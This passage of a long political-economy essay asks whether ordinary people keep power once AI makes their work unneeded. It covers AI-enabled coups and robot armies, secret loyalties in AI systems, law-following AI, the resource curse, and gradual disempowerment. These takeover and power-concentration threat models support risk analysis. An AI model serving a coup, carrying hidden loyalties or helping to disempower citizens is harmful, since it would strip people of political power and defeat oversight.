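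The argument requires machines only in the jobs whose holders could stop a coup, and an army might automate those early for fear of falling behind a rival. Its weakness is that other people would have machines too. A general with one loyal robot division might face a legislature, a police force and several other divisions with robots of their own. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore want governments and companies to spread access to the best systems and to have outsiders inspect them for hidden loyalties.

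### Who gives the machines their orders

Paul Christiano made the best case against despair in the comments on *The benevolence of the butcher*. He pointed out that American arms manufacturers could in theory equip a private army and overthrow the government today, but are nowhere near being able to do it in practice. States watch for private armies and have strong reasons to suppress them, so they would soon intervene if a tycoon began building automated tanks.

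He added that the rich depend on the state as well. A shareholder owns a factory only because courts and police will back the claim. If machines do what the law or their designers specify, formal authority will matter more than it does now, and the law gives the government command of the army and the power to tax the owners. An elected government might control robots more closely than it controls human officials, who can delay carrying out orders. He thought the checks that now depend on people's reluctance should be built into the formal rules.

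Christiano conceded that revolts and coups now act as a rough safeguard against terrible government, and that AI would weaken it. He said armies will find it harder to verify what software will do than to inspect a tank, and people who want to break the law on a large scale may need fewer helpers. Another commenter replied that private armies are hard to raise in secret because they take so many people, and added, "An AI army doesn't snitch". dr_s expected existing institutions to last for a while out of inertia and then decay, because nobody powerful would need the people those institutions protect.

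Christiano's reply to dr_s about the 10,000 owners is convincing wherever a capable state gets its own machines first. It is much less convincing about the danger from whoever commands those machines. A chain of command that carries out orders faithfully gives more power to the person at the top. The United States has long required two people to handle a nuclear weapon, which protects against a rogue officer, but the president alone can order a launch. Robot armies would need a similar check at the top, such as requiring orders to be approved by people whom the president or prime minister cannot dismiss.

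### Machines that say no

Some researchers want the machines to refuse unlawful orders. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to obey the law even when their users tell them not to, especially agents that work for governments. The researchers fear "AI henchmen", who would do what a human official would balk at. Soldiers in many countries already have a duty to disobey plainly unlawful orders. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and tells it to refuse help with illegitimate seizures of power even if Anthropic asks. But the document covers only the company's general-purpose models, and a military might well want a specialised one.

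The proposal is compatible with AI that does what its operators want, if the operators or a legislature set the limits in advance. People may readily agree to such limits while nobody knows who will be in charge later. The limits would then have to hold even if a leader wanted to retrain or replace the machines.

Law is also an imperfect guide. In a dictatorship, an order to shoot demonstrators may be legal, so a law-abiding robot would obey it. And in a crisis, nobody may yet know what the law requires. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to parliament. Many of them dawdled, and within three hours lawmakers had entered the building and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it gave some of the credit for that vote to soldiers and police who had carried out their orders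 half-heartedly. They hesitated without waiting for a legal ruling, and it is hard to write a rule that would make a machine do so at the right moment.

Machines running copies of one model would also probably all respond to an order in the same way, whereas individual soldiers may decide differently. If every machine refused, that could stop an unlawful order completely, but a single change to the software could remove all their objections at once.

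Companies that supply the AI can refuse too. In February 2026, the US Defense Department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let it be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets with no human involvement. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that AI could assemble scattered, legally available records into a detailed picture of anyone's life. He also argued that current models were not reliable enough to run such weapons, though he did not rule them out permanently. The department replied that it had no intention of doing either, but that a private company could not dictate terms to the military.

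President Donald Trump then told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the department declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for firms that might expose the military to sabotage by an adversary. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California suspended the measures in March. In April, however, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation while the case continued.

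The department had a point about democracy, since nobody elected Anthropic, and a company that can veto surveillance could also veto something voters want. But a legislature could have set the limits Anthropic defended, and had not. Anthropic's refusal also did little to restrict what the government could buy. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced its own agreement to supply the department's classified networks, saying that the contract contained similar safeguards while allowing all lawful uses. One supplier's refusal does not protect people if the government can turn to another, as the Chinese government turned to other regiments in 1989.

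## What happens to people where the state does not live from their work?

Oil states are the closest existing example of a country where machines do the work, because their governments already need little labour from their people. An oilfield employs few people relative to the money it earns, and a government that controls one can pay its soldiers, officials and foreign suppliers while taxing almost nobody. Its people lose much of the leverage that their work would otherwise give them, though they can still revolt.

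### Two predictions about oil

Countries rich in oil or minerals often have slower growth, more civil wars and longer-lasting dictatorships than similar countries without them. Social scientists call this the resource curse. Some of the causes are economic. Oil exports push up the value of the currency, which makes a country's other exports more expensive, and governments that spend freely when the oil price is high have to make painful cuts when it falls.

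The political causes involve rents, meaning income well above what it costs to produce something. If a barrel of oil costs $10 to pump and sells for $70, most of the other $60 is rent, and it goes to whoever controls the well. *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (Ross, 2001) quotes the economist Hazem Beblawi's stricter definition of the rentier state, in which foreigners pay the rents, the state receives them directly and only a few people help produce them.

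Researchers have made opposite predictions about how a state treats its people when it does not live from their work. Specialists on the Middle East expected rulers to buy people off with free schools and clinics, cheap fuel and government jobs, so that they would stay out of politics. Economists and political scientists who build formal models, including Acemoglu and Robinson, expected rulers to neglect them. A ruler who earns nothing from healthier or better-educated workers has little reason to pay for clinics and schools, and educated people might organise against him.

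Drago and Laine's *The Intelligence Curse* rests on the prediction that states will neglect people whose work they do not need. It compares AI to oil because AI takes huge amounts of capital, a few companies and states will probably control it, and its owners will not need ordinary people for revenue. Its main example is the Democratic Republic of Congo, where minerals are worth an estimated $24 trillion but nearly three-quarters of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. This is a poor example, because most of those minerals are still in the ground and the country has had decades of war. States that actually receive the money from their resources are a better test.

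### Oil and democracy

Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those whose economies relied more on oil exports had more authoritarian governments, even outside the Middle East. Exports of other minerals had a similar effect, but exports of crops did not. That fits the theory, because farming needs many workers and the money usually reaches farmers before it reaches the government.

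Ross found some support for three explanations. Governments with oil money can keep taxes low and hand out favours, so people demand less of them. These governments can also afford more police and soldiers. And growth from oil does little to spread schooling and skilled work, which often help bring about democracy.

In 2011 the political scientists Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged this line of research. Oil countries differ from others in their history and culture, which might explain their politics, so Haber and Menaldo compared each country with itself over time, using records from as far back as 1800. They found that more resource income went with less democracy in only eight of the 53 countries that relied on oil or minerals. It went with more democracy in 19, and the other 26 showed no clear pattern.

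*The Big Oil Change* (Andersen and Ross, 2014) re-examined the same data and reached a different conclusion. No country produced much oil for its size before 1918, and for decades afterwards foreign companies kept most of the rents. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced better terms on the companies. By one estimate, governments' share of oil profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% in 1974. Between 1940 and 1980, countries with and without oil became democracies at almost the same rate. After 1980, countries without oil became democracies more than twice as often as countries with oil, and five times as often as countries that produced at least $500 of oil per person.

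Oil states became slightly more democratic after the 1970s, but other countries moved much further toward democracy in the same years. Comparing each country only with its own past misses this difference, so the oil states' small gains can look like evidence against a resource curse.

The timing makes this reply persuasive, because oil began to hold democracy back at about the time governments began receiving the money. Andersen and Ross acknowledge that they cannot prove nationalisation was the cause. Oil makes a dictator harder to remove, but they estimate that it explains only about 3% to 4.5% of the changes in democracy scores within the affected countries after 1984.

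### Richer, with less say

People's living standards can still rise. *The Resource Curse Exorcised* (Smith, 2013) studied countries that had not been rich in natural resources until they made major discoveries after 1950. Income per head rose and stayed higher, schooling improved and fewer infants died, but democratic institutions grew weaker. On average, these countries came closer to the future in which people live better but lose their political say than to the one in which they starve.

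Many other studies have found worse health and schooling in oil states. Eibl and Hertog (2023), in *From Rents to Welfare*, think the method used in most of these studies exaggerates the harm. Researchers usually compare countries with similar national incomes, but oil raises national income almost at once. They therefore compare a poor country that has struck oil with countries that grew rich over generations by educating their workers, and the oil country looks worse. The right comparison would be with the same country without oil, which nobody can observe.

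### Democracies that found oil

Rich democracies are developing much of the most advanced AI, so it matters whether democracy protects a country from the resource curse. *The heterogeneous effect of oil discoveries on democracy* (Masi and Ricciuti, 2019) examined 12 developing countries whose oil discoveries peaked in the 1970s or later. It compared each with an average of countries without such discoveries, giving more weight to those that had been most similar beforehand. Most of the 12 ended up less democratic than their comparisons. On a democracy scale from −10 to 10, Cameroon averaged −4 about 25 years after its peak, while its comparison averaged 5. India and Colombia, the only two that had been strongly democratic before their peaks, did not change significantly.

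Drago and Laine cite this study as evidence that established democracies avoid the harm, but that evidence rests on only two countries, and one of them, India, hardly had an oil boom. Natural resources brought in only about 2% of India's national income in the years before its peak. The comparisons can also mislead. The study compares Brazil mostly with Portugal, where a revolution led by soldiers ended the dictatorship in 1974, the year before Brazil's discoveries peaked. That revolution may explain more of the gap that then opened between the two countries than Brazil's oil does.

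Larger samples show the same pattern. The University of Sussex's *Resource curse or resource blessing* describes a study that followed 1,255 leaders in 158 countries from 1950 to 2010. Giant oil discoveries made leaders safer in office only where democracy was weak, while mineral discoveries made them safer everywhere. Guyana, which began pumping oil in 2019, has so far remained a democracy. Swenson and Schmoll argue in *Ballots over Barrels* that the serious threats to the country's stability come from ethnic division and winner-take-all elections, and they find little sign that oil has made a coup or civil war more likely.

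Democracy seems to make the resource curse less likely, but it does not rule it out, as Venezuela shows. The country had held competitive elections for four decades when Hugo Chávez became president in 1999. He and his successor used oil money to reward supporters while they took control of the courts and the electoral authorities.

### A sultan who refused to build schools

People under a dictatorship may do well or badly out of the same amount of oil. Eibl and Hertog start their study with Oman, which Sultan Qaboos ruled from 1970, and Equatorial Guinea, which Teodoro Obiang has ruled since 1979. Both countries had resource rents slightly above $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014.

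| Deaths per 1,000 live births | 1971 | 2010 | Regional average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oman (child mortality) | 159 | 9 | 32 |
| Equatorial Guinea (infant mortality) | 263 | 109 | 89 |

The regional averages are for the Middle East and sub-Saharan Africa. Infant mortality normally covers only the first year of life, so a like-for-like comparison might make Equatorial Guinea look even worse. But the table is unfair to Equatorial Guinea because it produced little oil until the mid-1990s and so had far less time to spend the money than Oman, which began exporting in 1967. Even so, fifteen years of oil income would have paid for many clinics, but most of it went to the president's small circle.

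Oman's own history is better evidence, because the same country went through both neglect and generosity within a few years. Qaboos's father, Sultan Said, hated debt and refused to share the new oil money. His 1968 budget gave 75% to defence, 1.3% to health and 0.8% to education. He thought schools would breed rebels, and told British diplomats, "This is why you lost India, you educated the people".

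Even without the schools, an insurgency began in 1965 in Dhofar, in the south. It became openly Marxist in 1968 and set out to liberate the whole country. Many of its fighters had joined because they were hungry and saw life improving in neighbouring oil states. A second group started organising in the towns in 1969 and attacked the armed forces on the mainland the following year. In July 1970 Qaboos overthrew his father with British support.

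Qaboos ordered schools, clinics and water supplies within days. The number of pupils rose from 750 in June to 10,000 by the end of the year, and the number of schools rose from 3 in 1970 to 68 in 1973. Government spending more than doubled in 1971 and grew by another 70% in 1972. British dispatches record that he thought rapid development essential to the stability of his rule. Alongside this development, he still spent 45% of a much larger budget on defence and security in 1975, and by 1976 he had defeated the rebels.

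### Why fear made rulers generous

Eibl and Hertog argue that an oil ruler builds a welfare state when an organised movement with popular support threatens to take over the central government. Oil makes this affordable. For example, a ruler who receives 100 from oil can spend 30 on soldiers and 30 on clinics, and still keep 40. A ruler who collects only 30 in taxes has to choose between them, and will probably choose the soldiers. Separatists do not have the same effect, because better clinics are unlikely to satisfy people who want their own country.

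To see whether this held beyond Oman, they used expert ratings of how seriously movements had threatened governments around the world since 1950. They compared each threatened country with a weighted mix of unthreatened ones that had followed a similar path before the threat. In the 15 years after a threat to the central government, oil-rich countries gave people more equal access to health care and education, and secondary school enrolment rose by 15 percentage points more than it otherwise would have. The results for primary schools were mixed. Neither separatist movements nor threats in countries with little oil led to consistent improvements.

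Threats do not arise at random, and bad schools may help to cause them. Eibl and Hertog reply that a threatened country would then have started on a worse path, making later improvements harder to detect. Their result also seems to depend on what the rebels want, since it holds for left-wing movements, which usually demand redistribution, but not for religious and far-right ones, although there were few of those to study. The study does not test whether unthreatened oil rulers provide less than rulers without oil. Oman is a special case in some ways, because British advisers pushed for reform and a son was competing with his father. But Eibl and Hertog found that other Arabian monarchies, some with no colonial presence or palace coup, also expanded welfare after waves of unrest.

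In every group of countries, repression rose after a threat appeared. Rulers with oil used force and welfare together, much as Bismarck gave German workers pensions while banning their party's meetings.

Eibl and Hertog expect an oil ruler who faces no serious threat to share only with a narrow circle, and a robot army could put any ruler in that position. Oman offers one reason for hope, because its welfare state outlasted the rebellion that prompted it by decades. Eibl and Hertog say this is partly because cutting benefits risked giving opponents a cause to unite around. That risk exists only while people can still cause trouble, as Omanis could. When the Arab protests of 2011 reached the port of Sohar, Sultan Qaboos promised 50,000 new government jobs. There is no known case yet of a dictator's welfare state surviving after the people became unable to threaten him.

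### Does paying tax make people demand more?

People may also demand less of a rentier state if it does not tax them. Historians have long argued that parliaments gained power in England and elsewhere because kings needed taxes and taxpayers wanted something in return. Ross cites evidence on both sides. In Kuwait and Qatar, oil made rulers less answerable to the merchants who had once funded them. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little sign that heavy taxes in the Middle East had ever led people to demand democracy, though they did lead to revolts.

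Two randomised field experiments tested the idea. In 2016 the provincial government in Kananga, a large city in the Democratic Republic of Congo, sent collectors to ask for property tax in some neighbourhoods but not in others. *The Participation Dividend of Taxation* (Weigel 2020) compared 356 neighbourhoods. The share of owners who paid rose from 0.1% to 11.6%. Residents of the taxed neighbourhoods were about five percentage points more likely to attend a public meeting with officials or submit an evaluation of the government, an implied rise from around 16% to 21%. Taking part cost the average person as much as their household earned in a day.

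Most of the people the collectors approached paid nothing, so being asked to pay probably caused much of the effect. Weigel found that residents of taxed neighbourhoods came to believe the government had more money, lost less of it and had a greater duty to provide services. But for most people this was their first contact with formal taxation, and the International Centre for Tax and Development (ICTD) notes that the effect might fade as they get used to it.

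Paler (2013), in *Keeping the Public Purse*, ran a public awareness campaign with 1,863 people in Indonesia to compare how citizens respond to taxes and to windfalls such as oil money. According to the Center for Global Development's *Do Aid or Oil Revenue Windfalls Really Undermine Accountability?*, people were more motivated to monitor and punish their government when they paid taxes. A later team reanalysed Paler's data and reproduced seven of the eight claims it checked, according to FORRT's *Keeping the Public Purse*.

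Taxpayers seem to demand more, at least for a while, but neither experiment shows that a government would listen if it no longer needed their money. A state that lived from taxes on a few AI companies could perhaps keep citizens attentive by asking each of them for a small tax on whatever income it gave them. Citizens would then have a reason to take part in politics, but they could no longer threaten to withhold anything the government needed.

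### Norway's savings

Norway shows how well oil can turn out for ordinary people. Companies found a giant field in the Norwegian part of the North Sea in 1969, and the state took most of the rents through taxes and its own stakes in the fields. Today it taxes oil and gas profits at 78%. Parliament set up a sovereign wealth fund in 1990, and the government made the first deposit in 1996.

Norway's oil fund was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 per Norwegian. It invests only abroad, which keeps a large inflow of money from disrupting the rest of the economy. Citizens receive no direct payments from it. Under a guideline first adopted in 2001, governments should on average spend no more than the fund's expected real return, now estimated at 3% a year. This pays for roughly a quarter of the national budget. Governments could break the guideline, and have spent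 more in bad years, but the principal has kept growing.

Drago and Laine acknowledge that few countries could copy Norway's example. They cite the economist Steinar Holden, who points out that when the country found oil, it already had a stable democracy, capable and honest officials, working courts and a press that watched them all.

A more basic difference between Norway and a fully automated country is that Norway's government still depends on its people's work. By Drago and Laine's own figure, oil provides about 30% of state revenue, and the rest comes mostly from an ordinary economy in which most adults work and pay tax. A Norwegian government that let schools and hospitals decay would lose income as well as votes. Norway therefore shows that a democracy can handle a windfall responsibly while it still needs its people's work, which is easier than doing so once it no longer needs it.

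### Alaska's shrinking cheque

Alaska comes closer to paying people simply for being citizens. In 1976 its voters amended the state constitution to put at least a quarter of certain oil revenues into a permanent fund, whose principal the legislature cannot spend. Since 1982 the state has paid nearly every resident, including children, an annual dividend. Governor Jay Hammond wanted the payments partly because he expected people who received a cheque to defend the fund from politicians.

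For a long time, Alaska's voters protected the yearly dividend they receive from the state's oil fund. In 1999 the state asked them whether it could use some of the fund's earnings to pay for government, and 83% said no. But Alaska had abolished its income tax in 1980, so when the oil price collapsed in 2014, its budget collapsed too. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend, which cut each payment from roughly $2,050 to $1,022. Opponents sued, and the following year the state's supreme court ruled that the formula in the law did not guarantee the payment, because the legislature had to approve the money each year and the governor could veto it.

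In 2018 Alaskans elected as governor Mike Dunleavy, who had promised full dividends and repayment of the money cut from earlier ones, but legislators would not cut services enough to pay for this. The 2025 dividend was $1,000, while the old formula would have given around $3,800. The first dividend was also $1,000, but prices have more than tripled since then.

Alaska could have balanced its budget by bringing back an income tax instead of paying a smaller dividend. A $1,000 cut in everyone's dividend costs a person with an income of $10,000 a tenth of it, and a person with $200,000 half of one per cent, so the choice favoured the better-off. Still, no ruler pocketed the money, and most of it went to schools, roads and other services that Alaskans use.

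The constitution protects the principal in Alaska's scheme, and politicians have left it alone. But only an ordinary law protected the dividend, and politicians overrode that law as soon as they needed the money, even though nearly every voter received a dividend.

### Would AI be like oil?

Drago and Laine think AI would be worse than oil for ordinary people. Oil runs out, or the world stops buying it, and rulers who expect this have a reason to invest in other industries and in the people who would work in them. Saudi Arabia has been doing so since 2016. Oman plans to introduce an income tax on its highest earners in 2028, which would be the first in the Gulf. Oil states have also tended to become somewhat more democratic after production declines. AI chips wear out, but machines can make more of them, so a government that lived off AI would not have to prepare for losing its income.

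Even the worst oil regimes need engineers, clerks and soldiers, and a ruler who stops paying them will not last. Other countries have some power too, because an oil state must sell its oil and buy food, medicine and weapons, and they can refuse to trade with it. A fully automated country with enough land, energy and minerals could make all these things at home. Its government, unlike any oil ruler so far, would depend on nobody at home or abroad.

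Drago and Laine do not expect the threat of revolt to work as it did in Oman, because AI could help a state spot nearly every plot and drones could defeat an uprising. They add that rulers who buy off a revolt can always return to repression, although Oman's welfare state has lasted more than fifty years.

Other differences make AI look less dangerous than oil. Private companies, rather than governments, earn the money from AI directly, as foreign oil companies did with oil before the 1970s, and Andersen and Ross found no clear harm to democracy from oil in that period. A government that wants a share has to tax the companies under laws that courts and legislatures can examine. But this arrangement could leave the companies with too much power, a danger that research on oil dictators does little to explain.

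AI might not produce large rents. Oil does because cheap oilfields are scarce and exporting countries limit supply. If several companies sell similar AI, competition could push its price close to what it costs to run, and customers with money to spend would get most of the benefit through lower prices. The rents would then go to the owners of whatever was still scarce, such as land, energy or the best chips.

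The strongest objection to the comparison is that most oil dictatorships were poor and badly governed before they found oil. The United States, where the leading AI companies are based, has had elected governments, independent courts and a professional civil service for generations, though China, the other leading AI power, is a one-party state. Norway is the better guide for rich democracies. Drago and Laine themselves think democracy is probably necessary to escape the curse. But oil was one industry among many in Norway, whereas full automation would replace the whole economy on which its democracy rests, possibly within a few years.

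Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. Taxes on company profits made up 11.5% of revenue in the average rich country in 2022. If that share rose towards the 30% that Norway gets from oil, or the 75% that Saudi Arabia does, they would conclude that the curse was taking hold. Such a rise would be a useful early sign that a government needs its people less, but it need not mean that they are treated badly, since Norway's population is among the best treated in the world.

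The small Gulf states provide better for their citizens than for the migrants their economies depend on. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants make up nearly nine-tenths of the population and do most of the work. They earn modest wages, usually have no path to citizenship, and can lose the right to stay if they lose their jobs. Citizens, whose work the economy needs much less, get well-paid government posts, housing and free health care because of their citizenship rather than their labour.

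A ruler can also take citizenship away. In May 2024 the emir of Kuwait dissolved the elected parliament and suspended parts of the constitution. Since then his government has revoked the citizenship of tens of thousands of people, many of them women who had become Kuwaiti by marriage.

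## Would the vote be enough on its own?

The emir of Kuwait could dissolve parliament because he had never owed his position to it. Presidents and prime ministers in a democracy do owe their positions to voters, who do not need a job to vote. In principle, people whose work nobody wanted could therefore elect a government that taxed the machines and paid them the proceeds.

### Power on paper

Paul Christiano thinks this power could last. In his exchange with dr_s, he pointed out that people often hold power far out of proportion to their strength, as shareholders do. He doubted that labour's share of income, which he put at 60%, is the main reason American democracy doesn't collapse. He expected a democracy where work was worth nothing to be more stable than past monarchies, because elections settle who rules next and leave few rivals with a plausible claim. The argument also applies to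 owners, since once machines do all the work, an owner produces no more than anyone else.

dr_s answered that the government would still want what the owners' machines produced, and would want nothing from everyone else. Owners could get their way by lobbying, without risking a fight. And kings did lose their power once industry and firearms had made feudalism obsolete.

The point about lobbying is the stronger of the two, but full automation would also weaken a threat that companies can make today. A government that seizes a company now may lose its engineers and managers, but it wouldn't need them if machines ran the company. Owners would do better to move their machines abroad before the government acted.

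Even Christiano doubts that legislators will prepare in time. He thinks current taxes on investment gains are inefficient and unlikely to raise much, and that legislators probably won't replace them until they have to. If they never replace them, he thinks median income could fall very far below the mean.

### What the typical voter would choose

In 1981 the economists Allan Meltzer and Scott Richard set out why voters might demand a share. Suppose the state taxes all income at one rate and pays the proceeds out equally. People with below-average incomes gain from this, until the tax is so high that it loses too much revenue. In practically every country, a few very high incomes pull the mean above the median, so most voters have below-average incomes and want some redistribution. Two parties competing for a majority should both move towards the rate the voter in the middle prefers, since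 a party that offers anything else can lose to one that comes closer.

To add automation to this with invented numbers, suppose the mean income is 100 and a 10% tax loses 10% of its revenue to avoidance and lower investment, a 20% tax loses 20%, and so on.

| Middle voter's income before tax | Tax rate that voter prefers | Income after tax and payment |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 10% | 81 |
| 50 | 25% | 56 |
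| 0 | 50% | 25 |

A voter who loses all other income wants a tax five times as high, but still ends up with a quarter of the mean. If full automation also raised the mean tenfold, that quarter would be 250, about three times what the voter had at the start. On these assumptions, the vote prevents poverty but does not stop the average person from falling well below the mean. Voters would do better if the state taxed something that owners could not hide or move, such as land.

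*It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes a similar forecast. Voters may oppose wealth taxes today because growth depends on capitalism, but they may feel less generous towards immortal plutocrats who do no work. The essay describes it as fairly likely that governments will keep control of AI, and that voters will then tax fortunes until wealth evens out.

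History does not fit Meltzer and Richard's model well. If the model fully explained redistribution, the most unequal democracies would redistribute the most. But the United States redistributes much less than Sweden, even though its incomes before tax are more unequal. Scheve and Stasavage also found that giving all men the vote did not noticeably raise top tax rates. Poor people vote less often than rich people, and many voters care more about immigration or religion than about taxes. Some also fear they will lose their jobs if companies are taxed. Full automation would end that fear, but it would not remove the other reasons for low redistribution.

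### People who do not work

Rich democracies already support many people who do not work. OECD countries, most of which are rich, spend an average of about 8% of national income on public pensions, and Italy spends about 16%. The average income of people over 65 in OECD countries is nearly nine-tenths that of the whole population. Retired people receive these pensions even though they cannot strike and no government fears that they will revolt.

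In France, votes helped protect pensions after disruption had failed. In 2023 more than a million people marched against President Emmanuel Macron's plan to raise the retirement age from 62 to 64, and strikes left rubbish piled up in the streets of Paris. Macron's government pushed the plan through anyway, without a final vote in the lower house of parliament. An early election in 2024 left his allies much weaker, and in late 2025 his government suspended the reform to win the votes it needed to survive.

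Pensions may also create their own defenders. The political scientist Andrea Campbell argued in 2003 that Social Security, the American state pension, helped turn older people into the country's most politically active age group. It gave them a benefit to protect and an income that left them time for politics. The defenders of Alaska's dividend have been less effective.

But pensioners are an imperfect test. Most of them worked for decades and believe they have earned their pensions. The workers who pay for them expect to grow old too, and many would otherwise have to support their parents. American single mothers, who have neither advantage, have done much worse in the same democracy. In 1996 Congress replaced the main cash benefit for poor families with a programme that had time limits and work requirements. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a left-leaning think tank, calculates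 that the benefit reached 68 of every 100 families in poverty that year, and that its replacement has reached only about 21 in recent years.

Like pensioners, people without work under full automation would have too many votes for any party to ignore them as it can ignore a small, unpopular minority. They would be almost the whole electorate. But like those mothers, few of them would be able to say, after a generation, that they had earned their payments, and the owners who paid would never expect to need the same help. The example of pensioners also doesn't show whether democracy itself would survive, because pensioners vote in countries that still need everyone else's work.

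### A valley between two economies

In *Is democracy a fad?*, Ben Garfinkel (2021) argues that the vote probably would not be enough, at least over the very long run. States have existed for about five thousand years, and nearly all of them were dictatorships until the last two hundred. Trends of that length often reverse. Democracy lasted a couple of centuries in some ancient Greek cities before dying out, and European witch-hunting rose and vanished over a similar period. Garfinkel estimates about a four in five chance that a substantially smaller share of people will live in a proper democracy a thousand years from now than today, if people and states still exist.

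He also takes from Acemoglu and Robinson a reason to expect a reversal. Landed aristocrats had much to fear from voters because peasants could divide an estate among themselves and go on farming it. A car factory is harder to divide, and its owner can threaten to build the next one elsewhere. Industrial elites also gained from educated workers and had more to lose from strikes and riots, so they could tolerate democracy and found it dangerous to refuse.

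Automation would reverse each of these changes. Owners would gain nothing from other people's schooling and would have less to fear from mass unrest. Voters living on state payments might demand far more, because wealth would plainly have nothing to do with merit and dividing up investment income would disrupt little. Garfinkel suggests that democracy has flourished in the period between industrialisation and automation, and that this period may be about to end.

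By his argument, the higher the tax voters would choose in Meltzer and Richard's model, the more owners would gain by abolishing elections. In the table above, the middle voter chooses a tax of 10% while earning 80, and 50% after losing that income. The same incentive makes coups tempting in Acemoglu and Robinson's model. Whether owners could abolish elections would depend on who commanded the machines.

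The historical half of the argument is weaker than the economic half. A reader of the essay objected that Garfinkel gives a few examples of trends that reversed but no count of those that lasted, and Garfinkel agreed that someone should count them. We also can't infer much about countries that are already rich and democratic from the long history of dictatorship. In 1997 the political scientists Adam Przeworski and Fernando Limongi reported that no democracy had ever fallen in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. If wealth itself protects democracy, automation could make democracy safer. But all those rich countries also needed their people's work, so we can't tell from their record whether wealth or the need for workers protected their democracies.

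Boix (2021), in *AI and the Economic and Informational Foundations of Democracy*, is less pessimistic about the nearer future. He expects AI to widen inequality and possibly destabilise advanced democracies, but thinks faster growth and capable governments may reduce the damage.

### Elections that change little

The vote could also lose its influence while elections continue. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that elections are the most visible reason governments serve their citizens, but perhaps not the most important one. Governments also need people to pay taxes, staff offices, serve in the army and obey most laws without being forced. These needs give people some influence between elections, and AI could remove them all.

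Suppose taxes on AI companies come to fund the government, as oil funds a rentier state. Machines replace the clerks, judges and police officers who used to apply the law with some discretion. Ministers ask AI systems which laws to pass and how to write them, and the laws become too complicated for most voters to judge. People still vote, but the government now risks less by ignoring them or taking away their rights.

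Redistribution could make this worse. If a government paid everyone's income out of taxes on machines, citizens would depend on a government that no longer needed them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because people would solve their economic problem by relying more on a state that has less reason to care about them. A secret ballot would stop the government from withholding payments from individuals because of how they voted, but the government could still see which districts had voted against it.

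In *Anarchy as Architect* (2024), a formal model by MacInnes and colleagues, states can choose only among forms of society strong enough to survive competition with other states. A new technology can therefore leave everyone worse off if it makes a harsher kind of society more competitive. A country that spent much of its output on people who produced nothing might fall behind a rival that spent as much on weapons. The strength of this pressure depends on how fierce the competition is and what share of output goes to such people.

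Critics have mostly disputed who would lose power. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* accepts that governments would have less reason to serve citizens whose work had no value, but argues that power would pass to a small group of officials, executives and owners. If AI does what these people want, they would foresee any threat to their position and could agree to prevent it. The essay also argues that a gradual change leaves time to respond, and that everyone could have an AI to represent their political interests.

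That reply is convincing about leaders but less reassuring for ordinary people, because the officials best placed to respond would be the ones gaining power. However, a president's authority rests on law, as a citizen's vote does. If machines that follow the rules keep presidents in power, they might protect voters too. Voters are still in a weaker position, because a president gives orders every day, while they choose only every few years and need millions of others to agree before they can change anything.

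The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, finds the original argument persuasive and knows of no good solution. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises such scenarios for assuming that AI will keep advancing without interruption while people lose their influence. Voters who still have some influence could interrupt that advance.

### Whose wishes become law

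Even now, votes may give ordinary people little influence over policy. The political scientist Martin Gilens collected 1,779 survey questions about changes to American policy proposed between 1981 and 2002. For each change, he estimated support among poor, middle-income and affluent Americans (the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles of income) and checked whether it happened within four years. Using this data, he and Benjamin Page reported in 2014 that economic elites and business groups had substantial influence on policy, while average citizens had little or no independent influence.

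If that is right, the outlook is poor. Americans had jobs, paid taxes and served in the army throughout those years, so they had every other kind of leverage as well as the vote.

The finding is now in serious doubt. Affluent and middle-income people mostly want the same things (their preferences have a correlation of 0.94), so it is hard to tell which group Congress is listening to. Gilens therefore looked separately at proposals on which two income groups differed by more than ten percentage points. Enns (2026), in *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation*, shows that this can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups disappears in the combined data. Here is an invented example with four kinds of proposal.

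| Who likes it more | Support among the poor | Support among the affluent | Chance of becoming law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The affluent | 30% | 50% | 30% |
| The affluent | 50% | 70% | 40% |
| The poor | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| The poor | 70% | 50% | 30% |

In the first two rows, and again in the last two, proposals that more poor people support are more likely to pass. This pattern disappears when all four rows are taken together. The chance of a law then averages 30% whether 30%, 50% or 70% of the poor support it, but rises from 20% to 30% to 40% as support among the affluent rises by the same steps, so it looks as if only the affluent matter.

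These numbers could come from a Congress that listens only to the affluent, or from one that responds to everyone but gives an advantage to proposals the affluent like more, perhaps because the affluent set the agenda. Enns concludes that one cannot tell from Gilens's data whether Congress responds more to one income group than another. He finds that policy follows the wishes of the public as a whole, even after allowing for business groups and other organised interests.

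In an exchange on a statistics blog, *Is government policy actually “virtually unrelated to the desires of the low- and middle-income citizens”?* (2026), Enns responds to a challenge about the advantage that the affluent still have. His own paper reports that proposals are more likely to become law when the affluent like them more than other groups do. He replies that this would be a different mechanism from the one Gilens claimed. The distinction matters for political science, but it would make little difference to a poor person whose favoured proposals keep failing.

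Other re-analyses examine how often the disagreement matters. Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found that the rich and the middle agreed on more than 90% of proposals, and that when they disagreed the rich won 53% of the time. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that policy ends up about where it would if politicians represented only the middle. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that people in the middle get what they want too rarely for this to explain why they tolerate unequal influence.

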